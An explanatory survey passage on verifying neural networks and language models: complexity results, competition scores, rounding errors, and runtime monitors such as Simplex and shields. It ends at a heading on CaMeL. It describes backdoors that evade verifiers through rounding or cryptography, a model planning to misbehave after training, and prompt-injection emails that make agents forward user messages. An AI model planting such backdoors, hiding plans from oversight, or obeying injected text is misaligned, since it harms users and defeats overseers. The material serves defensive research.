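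However, a network's inputs are real numbers. If x, y and z are all 1/3, the formula also gives 1, although none of them is true. The network therefore needs a test that forces each input to be 0 or 1. The original test allowed a small tolerance, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that this makes the proof fail. An exact test is easy to build. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) is the distance from x to ½, which equals ½ only if x is 0 or 1.

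Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem is in NP. The original proof used the violating input as evidence, since running the network on it confirms the violation. But a real number may have infinitely many digits, and the proof gave no limit on the input's length. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which neurons are active. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly finds a violating input matching it or shows that there is none. If a linear program has a solution, it has one of limited length, so this also fixes the original proof.

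They attribute the difficulty to the ReLU neurons. If the number of these neurons is below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time. Without such a limit, the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

This result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be easy to verify. The annual competition for verifiers, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. In 2026 four tools solved all of them, according to Ladner and colleagues. Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. A program called Relusplitter gives a network more unstable neurons without changing the function it computes, which makes the same property harder to prove.

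### Competition results

Each task in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets none for "unknown". All tools run on cloud computers of equal cost, and most use a single graphics processor.

Seven tools took part in the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN settled 2,575 tasks in the main track, about 95 percent of them. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94 percent. Vibecheck, which two researchers had built in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

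The winner's results in 2026 varied widely between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
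| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The overall percentage is inflated because almost a third of the tasks concern the tiny sentence filters. Without them, the winner's share falls to 91 percent. The VGG-16 result is also less impressive than it looks, because some of its properties allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most neurons stable. The transformer and CIFAR-100 tasks, however, exclude properties that a simple method could already prove, so a verifier would do better on pictures chosen at random.

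These networks are small by current standards. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, which dates from 2014. The transformers in the table have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify.

### Wrong answers

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample in 2026. Agate had 955, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and alpha-beta-CROWN had one.

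The most dangerous mistake a verifier can make is to declare a false property proved, and it usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. For the 2025 competition, the developers of alpha-beta-CROWN therefore contributed 50 properties that each had a hidden counterexample. Their tool found all 50 counterexamples, but CORA declared 18 of the properties proved and NeuralSAT 12. The developers had an obvious advantage on their own test, but a verifier that fails to find a counterexample should still not declare the property proved.

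Other benchmarks can reward such mistakes. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 transformer properties, far more than the winner had. The designers had removed properties with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have received the same score. It is therefore unclear from the score whether ACT's result reflects a better method or a bug.

### Why bounds loosen with depth

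A verifier uses the bounds for one layer to calculate those for the next, so errors accumulate. Suppose one layer computes u = x + y and v = x − y, and the next computes (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2. Together they return x and y unchanged. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives −2 to 2 for u and v, and the same for the final values. Each such pair of layers doubles the width of the bounds, so after ten pairs they are about a thousand times too wide.

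Linear bounds avoid this error because they keep track of x and y, but they lose precision at unstable neurons. If such a neuron's input lies between l and u, the upper line exceeds the ReLU by as much as −lu/(u − l). This maximum is 0.5 for a range of −1 to 1, and 1 for a range of −2 to 2. Loose bounds in one layer therefore cause larger errors in the next and make more neurons appear unstable.

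Choosing better lines can improve the bounds only to a limited extent. A relaxation is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Verifiers use convex relaxations because they are easy to optimise over. For a single unstable ReLU, the smallest convex relaxation is the triangle between the function and its upper line. In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of methods, including CROWN, cannot give a better bound than a linear program that uses this triangle for every neuron, given the same l and u. They solved such programs exactly, using more than 22 years of processor time, but a large gap remained between the distances for which they could prove robustness and those at which attacks succeeded.

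They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It is why no choice of slope gave a bound below 0.75 for the small network in the previous section.

A different network for the same function might be easier to bound. In 2020 Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it closely and has nearly exact bounds even under interval arithmetic, but the networks in the proof are too large to be practical. In 2024 Baader and other colleagues proved that no ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers exactly has exact triangle bounds on every region. Relaxations that treat several neurons together are tighter, but Yuhao Mao and colleagues showed that they cannot give exact bounds for all networks either. Verifiers therefore still have to split the problem into cases.

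### Training networks to be verifiable

Instead of improving the verifier, people can train networks that are easier to verify. Besides the loss on each example, certified training reduces an upper bound on the loss over the example's whole neighbourhood, which it calculates with interval arithmetic. One leading method, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − λ) · (loss on the worst nearby input an attack finds) + λ · (upper bound on the loss nearby).

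A larger λ makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

The standard measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has somewhat larger ones in 200. The permitted change is measured in steps on a colour scale from 0 to 255. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per picture.

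| Data set and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

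Ordinary training easily reaches 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Protecting against barely noticeable changes of eight steps therefore lowers accuracy by almost 40 percentage points, too large a loss for most uses, and even then the proofs cover only about a third of the pictures.

The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. For changes of two steps, the share of properties that hold is between 66 and 73 percent for the standard network and between 60 and 75 percent for the wide one, depending on how many of the unsettled properties are true. The wide network may be more robust, but the verifier is too slow to determine whether it is.

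### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing scales further because it never looks inside the network. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues worked out its exact guarantee in 2019. Given a classifier f, they define a new classifier g that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c is most likely.

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each input number. Suppose the most common class has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. Then g gives the same answer for every input within the distance

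R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is 0.64.

To see why, suppose a straight boundary separates the winning class from the rest. If the noisy copies of x land on the winning side with probability p, then x is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary, and an attacker has to move x that far before the probability drops to one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that a straight boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for boundaries of any shape.

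Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the paper estimates it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and uses a lower limit that is correct with 99.9 percent confidence. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and the stated radius may be too large for at most about one picture in a thousand. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit on p is about 0.99993 and R is at most 3.8σ.

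The method only requires running the network. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test pictures from ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, at a radius of 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71 percent by first removing the noise with an image-generating model. That model and the classifier together had more than 800 million parameters, far more than VGG-16.

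However, R measures the straight-line distance between two pictures, taking all pixels together. If an attacker changes all 150,528 numbers in a picture equally, a radius of 0.5 allows each to move by only a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The guarantee also applies to g, not f, so a product that relies on it has to run the network many times for each answer.

### Rounding in the deployed program

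Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over the real numbers. The deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after every operation. Consider

d(x) = x − ((x + 10⁸) − 10⁸), for x between 0 and 1.

Over the real numbers, d(x) is always 0. A 32-bit floating-point number has only about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds x + 10⁸ to 10⁸, and d(x) comes out as x. A malicious designer could use d(x) to switch on hidden behaviour that a proof over the real numbers rules out. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two attacks that exploit rounding. Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that verifiers miss if they ignore rounding. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that ordinary trained networks are vulnerable too. They found inputs that violated robustness properties a verifier had reported as proved.

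The order of operations also matters, since (x + 10⁸) − 10⁸ and x + (10⁸ − 10⁸) give different results. The standard file format for networks doesn't fix this order. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, and software libraries may choose a different algorithm from one run to the next. In 2025 Attila Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier the team tested gave wrong results for these networks, including methods that correctly bound the real-number output.

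Rounding also affected VNN-COMP. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. The tool NNV reported proofs of 190 of 200 CIFAR-100 properties, and alpha-beta-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so they contradicted each other on at least 19. Under the strict rule for accepting counterexamples, both tools kept their points. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong. Since 2026 a counterexample that works only within a small tolerance earns points but does not refute another tool's proof.

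Verifiers can allow for rounding by adding a margin. If a program adds n products in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, the result is off by at most about

n · 6 × 10⁻⁸ · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|).

A verifier can widen each neuron's bounds by this margin and carry the wider bounds forward. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, where the absolute values of the products add up to 10, the margin is 0.0006. For d(x), the margin is several units, so the verifier would no longer prove that d(x) is 0. The formula assumes that the program computes a plain sum at the stated precision, which some fast algorithms do not.

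PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Developers can also deploy networks that use 8-bit integers, because integer addition is exact in any order as long as the total fits. Cordeiro and colleagues note that such networks need different verification methods. In principle, people could also verify the program code itself, but code of this size is difficult for existing software verifiers.

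Rounding can make the verifier's own calculations wrong too. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, therefore produces a proof that a separate program can check. The first checker also used floating-point numbers, while a later one uses exact arithmetic but is slower. Exact checking makes the claim about the formula more reliable, but the claim still does not cover the deployed program.

### Proofs after retraining

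A proof about a network applies to one set of weights, and retraining changes nearly all of them. Even repeating the same training on another platform doesn't reproduce the original network. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching platforms changed the accuracy by 2.9 percent.

If a verified network changes only slightly, people can sometimes reuse the old result. Suppose they have proved that f(x) ≤ 0.5 for every input x in a region, and then compress the network f into a smaller one, g. If they can prove that f and g never differ by more than 0.1 in that region, then g(x) ≤ 0.6 there. This is enough only if the requirement allows outputs as high as 0.6.

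When a network is modified slightly, a verifier can also reuse the way the old proof divided the problem into cases. It starts with those cases and recalculates the bounds with the new weights, so the new proof is as sound as one from scratch. In 2023 Shubham Ugare and colleagues found that this made verification 2.4 times faster on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for ACAS Xu.

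Small networks are easy to verify again after retraining. Under the time limits of the 2026 competition, checking all 186 ACAS Xu properties takes at most six hours. Rechecking larger networks takes longer. In the tests of the six certified-training networks, about 35 days of computing time went to 2,994 properties that timed out without an answer, and each retraining would require a new attempt.

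## What can be proved about language models

A prompt is a sequence of tokens, so a model with a vocabulary of V tokens has about Vⁿ possible prompts of up to n tokens. Many current models have vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more and accept about a million tokens at once, which gives at least 10^5,000,000 prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^20 four-token prompts alone, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

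*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only send prompts and read the answers must, in the worst case, try every prompt. If it declares a model safe after skipping one prompt, it would also wrongly pass another model that differs only in giving a forbidden answer to that prompt. Doing better requires using the model's weights or restricting the permitted prompts.

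Nobody has a precise definition of a harmful reply, so most of this work concerns outputs that a program can recognise, such as a particular token or a known secret.

### Verifiers that read the weights

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and its layers update these lists in turn. For each position, the attention step computes a weighted average of information from other positions. It compares a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each of the others, and language models use softmax to turn the results into weights. Many theoretical papers instead use hard attention, which gives all the weight to the best match.

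A basic question about a transformer is whether any text makes it produce a given output. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that no procedure can answer this for every transformer with hard attention and sufficiently detailed position codes (the numbers that mark each token's position). Their proof uses a puzzle in which the player lays rows of one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on, following rules about which tiles may be neighbours, and has to finish with a prescribed tile. No procedure can tell for every set of rules whether the puzzle can be solved, because the rows can represent the successive states of a Turing machine. For any set of rules, a transformer can be built that reads a tiling as text, uses attention to compare each tile with its neighbours, and accepts only valid tilings. Deciding whether it accepts any text would therefore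 decide whether the puzzle can be solved.

That proof did not cover transformers that use softmax. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) settled the question for softmax transformers with only two layers and no position codes. These transformers cannot use the order of the tokens, but they can check polynomial equations about how often each token occurs. For example, if a text contains x a's and y b's, one could accept it only if x² = 2y² + 1. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no procedure can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. So no procedure can tell, for every such transformer, whether there is a text it accepts.

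The undecidability results need texts of unlimited length and numbers whose precision can grow with the text. Real models have neither, which makes the problem decidable but still hard:

| Precision | Text length | Does any text produce the given output? |
|---|---|---|
| grows with the text, even if only logarithmically | unlimited | undecidable |
| fixed number of bits | unlimited | decidable, but at least exponentially hard in the worst case |
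| any that a computer can handle | at most n tokens | NP-complete, if the time allowed may grow with n |

The middle row depends on which positions attention covers and on how positions are encoded. If attention always covers the whole text and the position codes repeat, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that a verifier needs to check only texts of up to exponential length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers whose attention covers only earlier positions, as in language models. Such a transformer of size N can count to about 2^(2^N), so the shortest text that produces the given output may be that long. For N = 10, this number has 309 digits.

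The bottom row is closest to practice, and puts transformers in the same class as ReLU networks. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, apply this result to a model that should never reveal a secret. If a prompt reveals the secret, anyone can confirm the leak by running the model on that prompt. Certifying that no prompt reveals it is co-NP-complete, so some safe models have no short certificate of safety that a computer can check quickly, unless NP equals co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If the model picks its tokens at random, certification can be harder still, because even for a single prompt the verifier may have to add up the probabilities of a huge number of possible runs.

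Feng and Stiller also found a design that is easy to certify. Tokens first interact only within short windows, and a single attention step then averages over the whole text. The model's choice between two outputs depends on the sign of β + A/B, where A and B are sums of contributions from each window. Because B is positive, this has the same sign as βB + A, so a program can find the worst text by working through the windows in order, without trying every combination. The problem is co-NP-complete again with two layers of attention over the whole text, and large language models have dozens of layers.

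These results concern a single pass through the network, but many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with suitable position codes can carry out any computation this way. So if the length of the reasoning is unlimited, no procedure can tell for every such model whether it finishes.

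As with ReLU networks, a particular trained model may be easier to verify than the worst case. But in 2024, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange found only limited work on verifying safety properties of transformers, and none of the methods was complete.

### Replacing the model with a simpler machine

Agarwal and colleagues propose converting the transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine that researchers already know how to analyse. It summarises the text so far in a list of r numbers, where r is its number of states. Each token w has a table M(w) that updates the list. The output for a text is

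f(w₁ … wₙ) = s · M(w₁) · … · M(wₙ) · t,

where s is the starting list and t turns the final list into a single number.

The conversion starts from a transformer with one attention layer. For a fixed query q, attention returns A/B, where A and B are running totals. When a token with key k and value v arrives, the updates are

A becomes A + v · e^(q·k), and B becomes B + e^(q·k).

A recurrent network, which reads a text token by token and keeps a fixed-size memory, can therefore compute the same result.

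The next step is to find an automaton for this recurrent network. The method builds a table, called a Hankel matrix, with a row for every beginning of a text and a column for every ending. Each cell contains the network's output for the two joined together. Suppose the output is simply the number of a's in the text:

| | (empty) | a | aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(empty)** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **a** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
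| **aa** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The third row is twice the second minus the first. Every further row is also a combination of the first two, so an automaton with two states is enough. In general, the automaton needs as many states as the rank of the table, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. If the rank is too high, a standard technique finds the best approximation with fewer states and gives a limit on the error.

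The method requires too much computation to be practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table for beginnings and endings of up to two tokens has about 10^20 cells, and each cell requires a run of the network. The resulting guarantee covers only texts of up to two tokens, of which there are about 10^10, so testing them all directly would take far fewer runs. Agarwal and colleagues describe this exponential growth in computation as the main barrier and have not tried the method on a real transformer.

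Each set of running totals is also valid for only one query. In a one-layer model without position codes, the query depends only on the last token, so a machine could keep separate totals for each token in the vocabulary. In deeper layers the query depends on the whole text, so there is no comparable list to keep totals for. Bergsträßer and colleagues found that for some transformers, the smallest equivalent ordinary finite automaton (without weights) is doubly exponentially larger, which is another reason to expect trouble with any conversion of this kind.

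If someone obtained an automaton with a proven limit on its error for every text, the limit would also hold for an attacker's prompts. Agarwal and colleagues also give a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton's. A model can pass this test and still behave differently from the automaton on rare texts, which an attacker would look for.

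### Using knowledge of the network to shorten a proof

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights how it computes its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such knowledge to prove lower bounds on accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different random start, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so they could also test every input and measure the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent.

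The networks had learned to give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and to copy whatever they attend to. Because attention takes an average, the proof doesn't have to check every input separately. In the input 31, 50, 7, 20, both 31 and 7 may shift the answer away from 50, but a mixture of the two can shift it no further than the worse one alone. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs that contain 50, end in 20 and use at most one of the other two numbers. It considers only three different numbers at a time, and the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

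Faster proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest:

| Proof | Approximate operations per model | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |

The last figure would have been 34.9 percent without a trick that shows how understanding helps. Suppose the proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can afford to vary only two of the three at once. Minimising f and g separately gives a poor bound, because y may take a different value in each. If g depends mostly on y, it is better to move its average over z, written ḡ(y), into the first term:

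min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)].

The second term is now close to zero, so little is lost. However, someone has to study the network to learn that g hardly depends on z.

The main obstacle is noise. The table that determines attention in these networks is a product of four smaller tables, each a simple pattern plus small irregularities. The irregularities mostly cancel, but nobody has a short explanation of why. A proof that simplifies each table separately has to assume that the irregularities add up in the worst way, which makes the bound worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that this will often happen in deeper networks.

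According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later work extended the method to other small tasks and obtained useful bounds for transformers trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and on more general group operations. More detailed explanations gave better bounds. People still write these proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. The paper explores deriving the proof from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network trained to break a model's internal values into simpler features. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a different kind of statement, for example that the tokens receiving the most attention stay the same under every perturbation in a bounded set.

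A bound on accuracy offers limited protection against an attacker. With a proved accuracy of 95.3 percent, the network may still be wrong on up to 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. In this small task, though, the proof identifies which inputs it covers, so a cautious system could refuse the others.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, hopes to avoid the problem of noise by giving up certainty. In 2022 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed heuristic arguments, which assume that quantities are independent unless there is a known connection. If two neurons are each active on one input in a thousand, the estimate is that both are active on one in a million. Someone who discovers a connection can revise the estimate, whereas a proof would have to allow for every possible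 connection from the start.

It can be possible to estimate the probability of an output even when no search can find an input that produces it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) considers a model that returns the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. No feasible search finds an input with a given hash, but it is easy to estimate that a random input has that hash with probability 2^−256.

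Wu and Hilton tested such estimates on transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They drew random prompts from eight distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often the model would rank a given token first. They chose tokens that the model ranks first between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion, and measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these events to occur even once in ordinary sampling.

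Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution q that makes the rare output more common. To correct for this, each prompt x that produces the output counts as p(x)/q(x) occurrences, where p is the original distribution. If a prompt is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p, it counts as a thousandth of an occurrence.

Another method works even if the rare output never appears in the samples. It records the model's internal values just before the last step and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes that the parts are also independent and combines the first part of each record with the second part of every other. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may lead to the rare output.

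Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method, and both beat ordinary sampling. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports weaknesses in both. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no prompt that produces them and estimates zero. The recombination method mostly overestimates, because the parts it recombines are uncorrelated but not independent. The paper instead splits a rare event into stages. If one prompt in a thousand reaches a certain score, and one in a thousand of those reaches a higher score, the probability of reaching the higher score is one in a million.

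ARC has since turned to simpler networks and a more general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton, describes it as the idea that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) provides such an algorithm for wide feed-forward networks with random weights. No one has yet done the same for large trained models. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation such an algorithm uses may be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people.

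In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center's eventual plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. This requires a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, so researchers still face the problem of specification. Wu and Hilton suggest defining buggy code as code in which another language model finds bugs, but the estimate would then depend on that model's judgement.

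Critics also doubt that the explanations would cover the most worrying behaviour. A model that behaves well in training but plans to misbehave later can perform well in training without that plan. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic sees no way to ensure that an explanation includes such a plan without also including countless irrelevant details. An ARC researcher replied that ARC has much clearer answers in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

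### Certificates from random samples

Sampling is the way to get a guarantee with the least computation, and it works for models of any size. If a tester draws m prompts at random and the model fails on none, then with 95 percent confidence its failure rate is at most about 3/m. Like randomised smoothing for image classifiers, sampling only requires running the model.

Feng and Stiller measured how much such a test can miss. They trained versions of two language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorise made-up secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. They wrote eight variants for each of four parts of a request, such as the role the user claims to have, and combined them into 4,096 prompts. They tried every prompt on 48 combinations of a secret and a trained model, and the model revealed the secret in 30 of them.

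A random sample of 256 prompts would be expected to miss every leak in 41 percent of those 30 cases. If w of the 4,096 prompts leak, the sample misses them all with probability about (15/16)^w, which is 94 percent for one leaking prompt and 64 percent for seven. Thirteen combinations had seven or fewer leaking prompts. After 256 prompts without a leak, a tester could say with 95 percent confidence only that at most 46 of the 4,096 leak. If only one prompt leaks, finding it with 95 percent probability requires testing 3,892 of the 4,096.

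Testing a model on all 4,096 prompts establishes how it behaves on those prompts, but only when it is run the same way. When Feng and Stiller ran the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, one of the 48 verdicts changed.

### Prompts chosen by an attacker

Estimates and samples describe a model's behavior on a particular distribution of prompts, but an attacker does not draw prompts from that distribution. If a model fails on one prompt in a billion, most users will never see a failure, but an attacker who finds a failing prompt can use it repeatedly.

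In principle, showing that the probability of failure is small enough rules out every failure. If each permitted prompt has a probability of at least δ and the total probability of failure is below δ, the model cannot fail on any of them. Wu and Hilton suggest a related test for a model that behaves well only in training, using a distribution broad enough to include every input the model might later receive. But with 10^5,000,000 prompts, δ is at most 10^−5,000,000, while the rarest outputs in their experiments had a probability of about 10^−9. The estimate would also need a proven limit on its error, which heuristic arguments do not provide. Training a model to lower the estimate could make the error larger, since training may find weights that make the estimate inaccurate instead of removing the failures. ARC therefore wants an estimator that remains accurate when models are trained against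 it.

A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. Feng and Stiller ran an automated search that repeatedly altered its prompts and received feedback on how much of the secret each reply contained. In a comparison of 30 combinations, 256 attempts failed to recover 15 of the secrets, but 10 of those leaked in the complete check of the 4,096 prompts.

If the attacker also trained the model, searching it for bad behaviour may be hopeless. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under common cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built backdoors for transformers that people without the secret trigger cannot feasibly activate, so even a very long search would not find the bad behaviour.

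## Checking a network's actions instead of the network

A language model only produces text. To send an email or move money, it needs a program that reads the text and carries out the request, and this program is ordinary software with a short list of operations. Engineers can leave the network unverified, assume any of its outputs may be wrong, and prove properties of the software that decides which outputs take effect. That software is a kind of reference monitor. Control engineers have long used the same approach for machines whose best controllers are too complicated to verify.

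### The Simplex architecture

A machine built on the Simplex architecture has two controllers. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally controls the machine. The baseline controller is simpler and may do the job badly, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe. A verified decision module chooses between them at each step. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in pacemakers and aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system for avoiding ground collisions whose baseline controller is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

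The proof relies on a set of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this set so that every state in it respects all the safety limits, and if the baseline controller takes over in one of them, all later states are in the set too. The invariant is that the machine is always in a recoverable state.

Take a car that drives towards a wall at speed v, with d metres to go. Its baseline controller brakes at a constant rate b, so it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. A state is recoverable if

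v²/(2b) ≤ d.

If v is 20 metres per second and b is 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres. Suppose the network now asks to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The decision module, which runs ten times a second, does the following:

1. It calculates the state a tenth of a second later. The speed will be 20.3 metres per second, and the car will be about 2 metres closer to the wall.
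2. It calculates the stopping distance from that state, which is 41.2 metres.
3. If the wall will still be at least that far away, it passes the command on. Otherwise, the baseline controller brakes.

A command from the network takes effect only if the next state is recoverable. Otherwise, the car brakes. Braking for a time t reduces both the stopping distance and the distance to the wall by vt − bt²/2, so the inequality stays true. By induction, the car never hits the wall. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof.

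The proof does depend on the brakes. If the road is icy and b is really 2, the car needs 100 metres to stop and the guarantee fails. But if engineers assume ice everywhere, the module will take control from the network much too early on dry roads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats this balance between safety and caution as the central difficulty of designing the switch. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that safety is also lost if a fault in the operating system crashes the baseline controller or the decision module. A verified kernel can isolate both from the network's software, and S3A's design moves them to a separate chip.

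Engineers don't have to verify the baseline controller in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced the proof of that controller with checks made while the system runs, and proved the resulting architecture safe. In their case study, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

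### Shielding

A shield lets the network choose actions but blocks some of them. Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge per step, whether it moves or waits, and must never run out while away from its charger. Let n be its charge and k its distance from the charger in steps.

A monitor that blocked only the last fatal step would act too late, because with one unit left and two steps to go, every action is fatal. The designers remove that state from the safe set. They then remove every state from which all actions lead to a removed state, such as two units and three steps, and repeat this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states are those with n ≥ k, which is the invariant.

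The shield allows an action only if every possible result lies in the remaining set. If the robot has five units of charge and is four steps from its charger, it may wait or return. The shield blocks a step away because that would leave the robot with four units, five steps from the charger. Every state in the set has at least one permitted action, so the robot can always continue safely. However, the invariant doesn't ensure that the robot does useful work, since a robot that never leaves its charger also satisfies it. The designers also need a model of what each action can do, with few enough states to check them all.

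### Prompt injection

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and gives it tools, such as functions that read files or send email. The model writes a tool call, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Some of that text comes from strangers. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a prompt injection as a case where the agent obeys text it was only meant to read, as if that text were an instruction. For example, an incoming email might tell the agent to forward all of its user's messages. The agent has its user's permissions, so the email works much like the Trojan horse that Bob gave Alice.

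In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) attributes prompt injection to trusted and untrusted text reaching the model in a single sequence of tokens. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions from only one part of that sequence. Developers can train a second model to detect attacks, but Willison considers even a 99 percent detection rate a failure because attackers will look for the attacks the detector misses.

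### How CaMeL works

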